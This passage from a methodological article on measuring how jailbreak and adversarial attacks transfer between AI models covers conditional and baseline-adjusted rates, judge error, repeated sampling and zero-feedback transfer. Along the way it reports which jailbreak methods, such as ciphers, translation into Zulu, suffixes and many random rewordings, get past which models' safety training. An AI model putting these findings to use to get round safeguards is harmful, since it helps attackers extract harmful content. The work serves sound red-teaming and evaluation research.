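*The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a study of networks that detect manipulated images, uses another measure, a "transferability score" equal to the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. In the detective-novel table, this is 24% ÷ 40% = 0.6. Because the score is a ratio of two rates and not a share of any set of attacks, it goes above 1 whenever the attacks work better on the target than on the source. It also doesn't depend on whether the same attacks succeeded on both.

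Applied to the 100 detective-novel attacks, the published definitions give these results:

| Published name | Source | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack success rate (TASR) | *SEMA* | Both ÷ source successes | 45% |
| Transfer ASR | *ICON* | Both ÷ source successes | 45% |
| Untargeted or targeted transfer rate | Inkawhich and colleagues | Both ÷ source successes | 45% |
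| Transferability | Korgul and colleagues | Both ÷ source successes | 45% |
| Fooling rate, evaluation section | Gu and colleagues | Both ÷ source successes | 45% |
| Fooling rate, glossary | Gu and colleagues | Target successes ÷ all | 24% |
| Transfer success rate (TSR) | *JailBound* | Target successes ÷ all | 24% |
| Transferability rate | Cai and colleagues | Both ÷ all | 18% |
| Transferability score | *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* | Target successes ÷ source successes | 0.6 |

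### Small denominators

Counting only the attacks that worked on the source makes the sample smaller, and if the source is robust, almost no attacks may remain. In the detective-novel example, the conditional rate is based on 40 attacks instead of 100. Its exact 95% interval is 29% to 62%, compared with 16% to 34% for the unconditional rate.

Some published cases are far more extreme. *SEMA* reports conditional rates for an existing attack, FlipAttack, on two standard collections of harmful requests. On the 520 requests of AdvBench, the attack worked on a small source model, Qwen2.5-3B, only 1.7% of the time, or about nine times. Its conditional rate from Qwen to GPT-4.1-mini was 11.1%, or one success in nine attacks (exact 95% interval 0.3% to 48%). On 159 requests from HarmBench, with Llama-3.1-8B as the source, the rate was 33.3%, or one success in three attacks (1% to 91%). The attack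 never worked on Qwen on HarmBench, so the table has a dash in place of that rate.

Without any filter, FlipAttack worked on GPT-4.1-mini for 31.4% of the AdvBench requests (about 163). An attacker who had filtered on Qwen would have kept nine attacks, one of which worked on GPT-4.1-mini. Qwen hardly ever refused these prompts, so the attacks probably failed there more because Qwen misunderstood them than because of its safety training. *SEMA* notes that models may not fully understand prompts from FlipAttack and similar methods. When the source is much less capable than the target, its failures are a poor guide to which attacks the target will resist.

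An experimenter can plan for this by dividing the expected number of source successes they want by the ASR on the source. A conditional rate based on 100 source successes requires running about 250 attacks at a source ASR of 40% and about 5,000 at 2%.

### Different survivors for each source

Conditional rates from two source models cover different sets of attacks, even if the experimenter started with the same 100. Suppose 50 of the attacks ask about old classics and 50 about new releases, and that 60% of the first kind and 10% of the second work on B, whether or not they worked on the source. If 40 attacks of each kind work on model A, then on average 24 + 4 = 28 of those 80 will also work on B, a conditional rate of 35%. If only 20 attacks about classics and none about new releases work on a stricter model D, then on average 12 of those 20 will also work on B, a rate of 60%.

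For either kind of novel, attacks transfer equally well from A and D. The overall rate is higher from D only because attacks for the hard requests fail on D and are left out of the denominator. Reporting the rates separately for classics and new releases would show this, as long as enough attacks of each kind remain. Another option is to keep only requests for which attacks worked on every source, but those are the easiest requests, and there are often very few of them.

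Fixing the inputs in advance avoids part of the problem. For each experiment, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) drew 5,000 images that all the models recognised correctly and computed success over all the altered versions, so every pair of models had the same starting images and the same denominator. Dropping the images whose altered versions failed on the source would have left a different set for each source model.

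Filtering inputs by whether models label them correctly before the attack is separate from filtering by whether the attack worked on the source, and papers do it in different ways. Inkawhich and colleagues keep images that both source and target label correctly before the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) requires this only of the target. Its ASR is calculated over the manipulated images that the target recognised as manipulated before the attack, and is the share of these that the target calls authentic afterwards, so each target has its own set of images. The denominator doesn't depend on success on the source, so a "conditional" rate of this kind is still unconditional in the sense of the two-by-two table.

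### Lucky successes on the source

An image classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time, but a language model that samples its answers may refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next. If an experimenter tries each attack once on the source and keeps the ones that work, some of them will have worked by chance.

Suppose 20 of 100 attacks are reliable and work on A 90% of the time, while the other 80 are weak and work 10% of the time. Trying each attack once will give about 18 successes from the reliable attacks and 8 from the weak ones. If the experimenter sends these 26 attacks to an exact copy of A, about 16.2 + 0.8 = 17 will work, so the conditional transfer rate from A to itself is about 65%.

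More generally, let $p_i$ be the probability that attack $i$ works on the source in one try and $q_i$ the probability that it works on the target. With many attacks, the conditional rate comes close to

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sum_i p_i}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i} \ \text{ if the target is a copy of the source.}$$

The second expression equals 1 only if each attack either always works or never works. A 50% rate on another target would look as if half the successes had been lost, even though most of that loss would also have occurred if the attacks had been repeated on the source.

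*SEMA* samples the models at temperature 1 and selects attacks based on one try each. The researchers average the results of repeated experiments, which makes the estimate more precise, but each repetition still selects some attacks that succeeded by luck. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't reliably prevent this either. Angell and colleagues note that two versions of GPT-4 gave varying answers even at that setting, and they consider a single response too weak a test of an attack.

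To fix this, the experimenter can retest every successful attack on the source, with the same settings and judge, and transfer only those that work again. In the example, the retest reduces the 26 attacks to about 17, and the share of weak ones falls from 31% to 5%. On a copy of A, the remaining attacks would work 86% of the time. More retests would raise this rate further but shrink the denominator.

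The retest also gives a benchmark for the original transfer rate. If 17 of the 26 attacks that worked on the source work again there, a transfer rate of 13 out of 26 is not much lower than the source's own repeat rate. It is therefore useful to report the repeat rate along with the transfer rates before and after the retest. The rate before the retest applies to an attacker who tries each attack once on the source and keeps those that work, while the rate after it applies to attacks that work reliably on the source.

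The experimenter should fix the number of retests and the pass mark in advance. With ten responses per attack, the pass mark could be eight successes. Angell and colleagues also collected ten responses per attack, but they use the average score to predict which attacks will transfer, so they don't need a pass mark on the source.

Individual attacks need retesting even when the overall ASR is stable. Korgul and colleagues ran their full benchmark once at temperature 0 and, on a sample of 120 tasks, found that ASRs differed by less than 3% over three runs. But different attacks can succeed in two runs with the same ASR, and this can change how many attacks count as successful on both the source and the target.

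Retesting doesn't catch every false success. If the judge mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, it will probably make the same mistake again. An altered image that barely crosses the source model's decision boundary, as in Katzir and Elovici's experiments, will pass every identical retest and still transfer badly.

### Reporting the whole table

Different readers need different rates, so a good report includes the four counts for each source-target pair, any filters on the inputs, and the result of the retest. Publishing the outcome of each attack is even better, because others can then compare sources on the same requests.

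A reader can't calculate the conditional rate from the two models' ASRs alone. If a paper reports only that 40 of 100 attacks worked on A and 24 on B, the number that worked on both could be anything from 0 to 24, so the conditional rate could be anything from 0% to 60%. With the number of attacks, both ASRs and the conditional rate, a reader can work out how many attacks worked on both models, only on A, only on B, and on neither.

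*SEMA* gives these for several existing attacks. The approximate counts below are for two of them, CoA and Jigsaw Puzzle, on AdvBench, with Qwen2.5-3B as the source and GPT-4.1-mini as the target. These counts hold only if the separately reported rates come from the same answers.

| | CoA | Jigsaw Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Works on both | 35 | 66 |
| Works on the source only | 23 | 53 |
| Works on the target only | 33 | 239 |
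| Works on neither | 429 | 162 |
| Conditional rate | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Unconditional rate | 13.1% | 58.7% |
| Rate among source failures | 7.1% | 59.6% |

CoA has a slightly higher conditional transfer rate than Jigsaw Puzzle, but Jigsaw Puzzle's unconditional rate is more than four times as high. Success on Qwen is a strong sign that a CoA prompt will work on GPT-4.1-mini, but it makes almost no difference for a Jigsaw Puzzle prompt. One likely reason is that the researchers had developed the CoA prompts in conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, the nominal target, and used Qwen only to filter them.

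## Subtracting what the target does without the attack

The conditional and unconditional transfer rates both count requests that the target would have answered without any attack. To calculate net transfer, the experimenter must also send the target the plain requests, and can then compare the two sets of answers in two ways.

### Two formulas for net transfer

Suppose the reader of detective novels asks a target model for the endings of 100 novels, once plainly and once with attacks built on another model. The target reveals 24 endings when asked plainly and 40 under attack, with 20 endings revealed both times.

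| | Answers under attack | Refuses under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the plain request | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Refuses the plain request | 20 | 56 | 76 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Let $a_i$ be 1 if the target complies with request $i$ under attack and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b_i$ be the same for the plain request. The usual measure of net transfer is the difference between the two rates:

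$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i) = 0.40 - 0.24 = 16 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The alternative is to count only the requests that the target refuses unaided:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i a_i(1-b_i)}{\sum_i (1-b_i)} = \frac{20}{76} \approx 26\%.$$

The attack gained 20 endings but lost 4 that the target would have produced if asked plainly. $\Delta$ subtracts those 4, and $r$ does not. An attacker who asks plainly first and attacks only after a refusal keeps those 4 and ends up with 44 endings, so $r$ better reflects that attacker's gain. $\Delta$ is the better measure for an attacker who attaches the attack to every request.

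Like the conditional transfer rate, $r$ can't be calculated from the two overall rates alone. Here they would allow anything from 21% to 53%.

The baseline also limits how large the difference can be. If a target already answers 52% of the plain requests, even a perfect attack can add only 48 percentage points. $r$ is therefore better for comparing targets with very different baselines, although it covers a different set of requests for each target.

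Random variation in a model's answers affects $r$ more than $\Delta$. Suppose the target has a 60% chance of answering each of 40 of the 100 requests, with or without the attack, and always refuses the rest. It will answer about 24 plain requests and about 24 under attack, so $\Delta$ is about zero, as it should be for a useless attack. But about 16 of the 76 plain requests it refused were ones it sometimes answers, and it will answer about 10 of those 16 under attack. This makes $r$ about 13%, even though the attack does nothing. To correct for this, the experimenter can resend the refused requests without the attack and count how many the target answers.

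If the experimenter keeps only the attacks that worked on the source, the baseline has to come from the same requests, because models often answer those more readily even without an attack. Suppose the attacks worked on the source for 40 of 100 requests. On the target, the attacks work for 18 of those 40, and the target answers 12 of the 40 without an attack. Net transfer is then 45% − 30% = 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 24% baseline for all 100 requests would give 21 points, which is too high.

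### When attacks do worse than plain requests

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu et al., 2024), also known as JailbreakRadar, tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. The researchers wrote or collected 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. Without a jailbreak, compliance was already high on every model, from 31% on Llama 2 to 52% on Vicuna.

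For the transfer test, attacks were built on Vicuna with nine of the methods and then tried on the other seven models. The table gives the average over the nine methods.

| Target | Plain requests | Transferred attacks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 | 38% | 58% | +20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 55% | +11 |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 44% | +6 |
| PaLM 2 | 47% | 52% | +5 |
| Llama 2 | 31% | 28% | −3 |
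| Llama 3 | 39% | 28% | −11 |
| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 28% | −11 |

In 36 of the 63 combinations of method and target, the attack did worse than the plain requests. Without the baseline, the 28% transfer rate to Llama 3 would suggest that the attacks had some success there. Chu and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may recognise the unusual form of jailbreak prompts as well as harmful content.

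Some researchers set negative differences to zero, as Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) do in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, a study of transfer among 13 open models. This biases averages upward because negative results no longer offset positive ones. The average difference in the table is 2.4 points, but replacing the three negative values with zeros raises it to 6.0.

The bias appears even when an attack has no effect. Suppose a test uses 25 requests, as the main transfer test of Meade and colleagues does, and each request has a 4% chance of switching from refusal to compliance under the attack and an equal chance of switching the other way. The true average difference is zero, but if negative results are set to zero, the average over many such experiments would be about 2 percentage points. Because the bias makes transfer look more successful, it would weaken a claim that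 attacks transfer, but not Meade and colleagues' conclusion that transfer is unreliable. Reporting negative differences as they are would avoid the bias.

### Requests that break no policy

The 2.4-point average in the JailbreakRadar data combines a rise in compliance in some categories with a fall in others. In ten of the 16 categories, including malware, terrorist content and illegal activities, the seven targets answered 3% to 29% of the plain requests. Transferred attacks raised compliance in all ten, by 14 points on average. In the other six, including adult content, political activities and impersonation, the targets answered 79% to 94% of the plain requests, and the attacks lowered compliance by about 15 points on average. So the attacks did transfer on the requests that models usually refuse, but the decreases in the other six categories offset most of that effect in the overall average.

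A high baseline can mean that the models are unsafe or that the requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these 160 requests are harmless. For example, the adult content category includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps and another for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They also checked ten political requests from the same collection against OpenAI's policy and found only one clear violation.

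Many of the political requests ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign emails, and give no details of the campaign. A reply of "yes" with a question about the details contains no campaign material. Llama 3 gave roughly this reply to the two requests Chouldechova and colleagues consider clearly allowed, and refused the one they consider a clear violation.

In the original study's defense, two people reviewed every request to make sure that it violated its category, and the categories came from a combined policy based on the rules of five companies. A request could break that combined policy without breaking OpenAI's. But Chu and colleagues also used the political requests to draw a conclusion about OpenAI's own prohibition, and OpenAI's policy is the right standard for that conclusion. The detailed check covers only ten requests, so the share of harmless requests among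 all 160 is unknown. The category baselines suggest that most of the harmless ones are in the six categories that models nearly always answer.

Chu and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. Their requests are still in use, for example in a set of 400 human-labelled answers that *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses to test automatic judges.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't fully correct for harmless requests. If an attack makes a model refuse a harmless question, $\Delta$ goes down, even though that refusal doesn't measure the attack's ability to get harmful content. Counting only requests the model refuses without the attack removes most of the harmless ones, but it also removes harmful requests that the model answers because its safety training is poor. It is better to check each request against a written policy before the test, drop those that don't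 break it, and report the baseline on the rest.

### The same judge and the same number of tries

The baseline and the attack rate are only comparable if the experimenter measures them in the same way. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that does this, from MLCommons, an industry association that develops shared tests for AI. The testers send each model 1,200 plain requests, along with versions of the same requests altered by a range of jailbreak techniques. One language model judges all the answers and sees the original plain request each time. The main result, called the Resilience Gap, is the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share under attack. Across 39 text models, the average share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a gap of 19.8 points.

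Using the same judge helps because part of its error cancels out. Suppose a judge recognises a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures as successes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge will report $t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$ on average. Subtracting the baseline gives

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (t-f)\,(\alpha_{\text{attack}} - \alpha_{\text{plain}}).$$

A useless attack gets a difference of zero when the same judge scores the target's responses with and without it, even if the judge is poor. If two different judges score them, the difference could be large in either direction.

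But the errors cancel only if the judge makes the same errors on both kinds of answers. Goel and colleagues checked their judge on answers to attack prompts, where it missed 17.1% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. It must wrongly flag a smaller share of safe answers to plain requests, because it reported only 20.1% of all answers to those requests as unsafe, and wrongly flagging 29.7% of the safe ones would have put that figure at 29.7% or higher.

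Some of the 19.8-point gap may therefore come from the judge. If the judge made no errors on plain requests and had the published error rates under attack, the true shares of unsafe answers would be about 20% and 19%, and the gap would vanish. This extreme case is unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out. Goel and colleagues say the judge isn't accurate enough for a finished benchmark. Having people label a sample of answers from both conditions would show how much of the gap is real.

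The attack and the plain request also need the same number of tries. If a target complies with a plain request 5% of the time, it will comply at least once in ten tries 40% of the time. Giving the attack ten tries and the plain request one would therefore add 35 points to the attack's measured effect that come only from the extra tries. Chu and colleagues allowed many methods up to 50 changes to the prompt but took their baseline from single answers, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeating the plain requests 50 times got Llama 2 to comply with 83% of them. The MLCommons benchmark avoids this problem by counting every answer separately, so extra attempts don't raise the rate.

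### Images that every classifier gets right

For image classifiers, the counterpart of a refused request is an image that the model labels correctly before the attack. Wang and colleagues test only on the *clean-correct subset*, the images that every system in the comparison labels correctly before the attack. Every system has a baseline error of zero on these images, so $\Delta$ and $r$ are equal, and all the systems are tested on the same images.

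Keeping only the images that every classifier gets right leaves a smaller and easier set. The weakest classifier in the study by Su and colleagues got only 41.5% of images right, so including it in a comparison would remove the other 58.5% for every classifier. The remaining images are probably harder to attack, since even the weak classifier recognises them. Adding or removing a classifier also changes the set, so rates from papers that compare different systems may not be comparable.

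Some defences that Wang and colleagues tested add random noise to an image before classifying it. A system with such a defence may get an image right once and wrong the next time without any attack, so its baseline error on the subset won't be exactly zero. Running the system a second time on the unaltered images would measure this error.

Jailbreak researchers can build the same kind of subset from requests that every target refuses without an attack. This makes $r$ cover the same requests for every target, but it can leave few requests. Including Vicuna as a target would remove about half of the 160 JailbreakRadar requests, because Vicuna answers 52% of them without an attack.

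### When the target can't do what the attack asks

An attack can fail because the model doesn't understand the prompt, as the FlipAttack results on Qwen suggested. This is a particular risk when a jailbreak encodes the request or translates it into a language that is rare in training data.

When Chu and colleagues translated the JailbreakRadar requests into Zulu, for example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 complied with 79% and 76% of them, while none of the other six models complied with more than 21%. PaLM 2 complied with 47% of the plain English requests and 1% of the Zulu ones. Its safety training is unlikely to have been so much better in Zulu than in English. Chu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the stronger models' ability to process such text, which gives attackers more ways to attack them.

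In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much ability models lose under a jailbreak, a loss called the *jailbreak tax*. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to multiple-choice questions from five biology benchmarks. Because the questions are harmless and have known answers, a drop in accuracy mainly reflects lost ability. The models were five versions of Anthropic's Claude, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much stronger Opus 4.6.

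Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 points), while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7% (7.1 points). The weaker models often failed at the decoding step. In transcripts from one of the benchmarks, Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and success at decoding correlated closely with accuracy (0.79). Haiku 4.5 also lost some accuracy on jailbreaks without ciphers, but the stronger models lost less than 10% on them.

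This can make a weak model look safer than a strong one. Suppose an attack gets past the safety training of both Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on half of the requests, and that it reduces their ability to give useful answers by the same percentages as their accuracy. If both would always give a useful answer without that reduction, the measured success rate would be about 33% on Haiku and 46% on Opus. The true difference might be larger, because a model that can't read a four-option question will still guess right a quarter of the time, but it can't answer a request for instructions by guessing.

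These results cover one family of models, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. They also measured lost ability separately from whether a jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's filters. The percentages therefore indicate only how high an attack success rate could be if the safeguards failed completely.

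For classifiers, Wang and colleagues adjust for the target by dividing the transfer ASR by the ASR of a direct attack on the same target. If 10% of transferred attacks and 20% of direct attacks succeed, the ratio is 0.5. This adjustment is useful when a target resists attacks in general, but less useful when the target is a language model that can't read a cipher, because direct attacks in that cipher would fail for the same reason and readers couldn't identify that reason from the ratio.

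A more direct check is to disguise harmless questions in the same way. Suppose the reader of detective novels sends model B 50 encoded questions about endings and gets 5 real endings. The reader then encodes 50 harmless questions about the same novels, such as where the story is set, and B answers only 10 correctly. The 10% success rate is then weak evidence of resistance, because B could apparently decode only about 20% of the questions. If B answered 45 of the harmless questions correctly, the 10% would be much better evidence.

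The harmless questions should be about as difficult as the harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on their most reasoning-heavy benchmark but by 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. In an early test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals lost 40%. A check with simple factual questions would therefore overestimate how well the target could carry out a complicated request.

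## Setting the number of attempts

If a request counts as a success when any attempt works, extra attempts can only raise the attack success rate, so readers can't interpret the rate without knowing how many attempts were allowed per request.

### Why the same input gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$ and draws one at random, with probabilities

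$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that model B, the rival publisher's chatbot, can begin its answer only with "Sorry" or "The", and that "Sorry" scores three points higher. At a temperature of 1, B begins with "The" about 5% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 0.2% of the time, and at 2 about 18%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

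Chouldechova and colleagues found that Llama 2's answers varied slightly between runs even under greedy decoding, as GPT-4's do at temperature 0. They suspect the causes are low-precision arithmetic and splitting the model across several processors.

### At least one success in K tries

Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One try fails with probability $1-p$, and all $K$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

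$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$, so an attack that fails 99 times out of 100 would almost always count as a success. The formula assumes that each try starts a new conversation and that nobody intervenes. If the provider suspends the account after 20 tries, the chance falls to about 18%.

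The formula applies to a single request. Over $n$ requests with different chances $p_i$, the expected rate is

$$\text{ASR}(K) = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^K,$$

and the average of the $p_i$ isn't enough to calculate it. In each row of this table, the average chance per try is 2%.

| Chance of success per try | One try | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2% on every request | 2% | 64% |
| 20% on a tenth of requests, 0% on the rest | 2% | 10% |
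| 100% on 2% of requests, 0% on the rest | 2% | 2% |

For a given average single-try success rate, the success rate over $K > 1$ tries is highest when every request has the same chance of success. Applying the simple formula to a published single-try rate therefore gives an upper limit, which may be far above the true rate. To measure the rate at 50 tries, an experimenter has to try each request repeatedly.

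### The best of 392 answers against a single answer

The mismatched comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced the Generation Exploitation attack. The attack changes the settings for drawing tokens but not the request. Huang and colleagues drew eight answers from Llama 2 13B Chat under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a judge decided whether it was a success. They reported a success rate of 0.89.

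The comparison method was GCG, the suffix-tuning attack of Zou and colleagues. The experimenters ran it for 500 steps on each request, then sampled one answer using the final suffix. Its success rate was 0.31.

The 0.89 estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 answers is harmful, and the 0.31 estimates how often a single answer is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, using suffixes from its 500 steps.

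They then repeated the experiment on the same 100 requests to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They drew 49 answers per request under every setting and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. On the 13B model, the single-answer success rate stayed near 0.2 under most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. (On the smaller 7B model, the single-answer rate also rose more clearly.)

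The best-of-49 rate can rise while the single-answer rate stays the same because a higher temperature spreads the chances of success over more requests. Suppose that at a low temperature the model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. Both rates are then 20%. If a higher temperature changes the chance of compliance to 60% for the first 20 requests and 10% for the rest, the single-answer rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is over 99%. Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of shift. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one.

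A jailbreak should have to succeed more often than repeating the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat each plain JailbreakRadar request 50 times, at temperature 2.0, and got a success rate of 83%. With a similar budget, the best jailbreak that Chu and colleagues had tested on this model scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so Chouldechova and colleagues caution against a direct comparison, although they expect the judges to agree on most answers. The 83% may also overstate harm, because some of the requests are harmless and a judge's false positives accumulate over 50 tries. But both problems affect the 88% too, so that score is weak evidence that even the best jailbreak adds much to asking 50 times.

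### Tries on the source, tries on the target

In a transfer experiment, the attacker can make many attempts on the source model, the target model, or both. The attacker may also use the target's answers to decide what to send next. These choices affect the defender differently, so a single total of attempts isn't enough.

Attempts on the source model use the attacker's computing time. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) measures this computation as the total number of arithmetic operations, including those of any helper models. The count leaves out work done to prepare prompts in advance, so it is zero for a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks and understates the work of developing attacks that start from ready-made prompts.

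Several papers define a transfer attack by whether the attacker uses the target while building the attack. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses the term "zero-query attack" for one that the attacker builds on a surrogate and then replays on the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also requires zero queries to the target during construction. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts transfer-based attacks with query-based ones, which use the target's responses. These definitions do not limit how many finished attacks the attacker may then send.

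The stricter term *zero-feedback transfer* means that the attacker fixes every input, and the order in which to send them, before seeing any answer from the target. A zero-feedback attack may use one try or hundreds.

*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the number of tries matters even without feedback. The researchers built attack prompts on open models for 50 harmful requests, then sent the prompts to other models in two ways. In "one-shot" transfer, they sent only the prompt that had done best on the source model. In "multi-shot" transfer, they sent every prompt from the search, which is 240 per request at the paper's default settings. The table gives the results with Llama 2 7B as the source, next to those of PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompt after each answer from the target.

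| Target | Best prompt only | All prompts | PAIR, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 94% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12% | 62% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| o1-preview | 10% | 6% | 16% |

Both 34% and 94% are zero-feedback transfer rates from the same source to GPT-4o. The 34% rate is more relevant if the provider bans users quickly, and the 94% rate if an attacker can send hundreds of prompts unnoticed. The extra attempts don't make the estimate more precise, because there are still only 50 requests. With 47 successes, the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 99%.

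In the o1-preview row, the best prompt alone did better than the full set by only two requests (five against three). The full set should include the best prompt and so do at least as well, but the target may have answered the same prompt differently the second time.

An attack that uses the target's answers is no longer a transfer attack in this sense. Suppose the reader of detective novels sends B a framing that worked on A, and B refuses. The reader rewrites the question after each refusal until the ninth version works. That version was developed on B and may not work on A, so its success shows that B has a weakness the reader could find, but not that A shares it. The reader could measure how much starting with A's framing helped by repeating the search on B from the plain question.

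Attacks that use feedback from the target are still often called transfer attacks. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) notes that many methods for transfer to closed models rely on the target's outputs. The 2016 attacks on Amazon's and Google's classifiers and the CoA prompts in SEMA's comparison both relied on the target's answers, so neither meets the strict definition. An experimenter who tries ten finished suffixes on the target and reports only the best is also using feedback.

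*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposes a way to detect query-based attacks on image classifiers. It acknowledges that the method can't stop zero-query attacks, and that defences against zero-query attacks don't work against query-based ones. A low zero-feedback rate is therefore not evidence that the target would resist an attacker who adapts.

### How success grows with the number of tries

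Running every test thousands of times is expensive, so researchers look for a curve that predicts the attack success rate (ASR) at large $K$ from fewer attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied an attack that randomly changes a request until one version works. It found that $-\log(\text{ASR})$ falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts, and used this pattern to forecast results from a tenth of the samples.

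Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the pattern by the uneven chances of different requests. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $K$, this gives

$$1-\text{ASR}(K) \approx C\,K^{-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. If there are many of them, $\alpha$ is small and the rate climbs slowly towards 100%.

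In the paper's test on 159 requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges, the formula used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The obvious alternative, which uses each request's observed success rate as $p$ in $1-(1-p)^K$, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a request with no success in the first 100 tries will never succeed. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% per try has about a 61% chance of no success in 100 tries, but a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000.

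In these experiments, the number of tries also changed which of two attacks did better. One attack, ADV-LLM, uses a model trained to write suffixes against Llama 3 8B, so its results on GPT-4.1-mini are transfer rates. On a single try, it did better than random changes to letters and capitals. By 15 tries the random changes had overtaken it, and at 1,000 tries they succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

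Prediction doesn't always work so well. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied a version of the same method to attacks on small open models, where many requests never succeeded in 100 tries. The fitted curve didn't match even the measured rate at 100 tries, so the paper draws no conclusions about larger budgets. A forecast is more credible if it first predicts results that the researchers left out of the fit.

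Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that the share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls as a power of $K$ without an attack, but exponentially under a strong one. In the paper's theoretical model, the exponential part appears when even the most resistant request has some minimum chance of success on each try. Under attack, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent away from the power law, while the curve for a stronger GPT model stayed close to it.

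Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponential part may result from testing a finite list of requests. Once nearly every request has succeeded, the curve depends on the single hardest one, and the probability that one request still hasn't succeeded after $K$ tries always falls exponentially. In tests with 400 requests, the curves for smaller random subsets became exponential earlier, as this explanation predicts. Biroli used a different attack, mostly random noise added to the model's internal representation of the prompt, so the result doesn't establish what caused the pattern in Halder and colleagues' data.

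Biroli also found no fixed power law. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, so a straight line fitted to the early part of the curve poorly predicted the later part. The tests covered only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

### New wordings and repeated answers

A budget of 100 tries can mean 100 wordings with one answer each, or one wording with 100 answers. Suppose half of all wordings of a question always work on B and the other half never do. Trying ten random wordings once each would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time, while trying one random wording ten times would succeed only 50% of the time.

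Biroli found that new wordings and repeated answers were about equally useful at first, but repeated answers soon brought diminishing returns. According to the fitted model, this begins at about six answers per wording for Qwen2.5 3B and at fewer than two for Llama 3.1 8B. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of tries reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods, and they recommend giving every method the same number of responses. Because the ranking can also depend on how those responses are arranged, a paper should report both the number of wordings and the number of answers to each.

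### Time to the first failure

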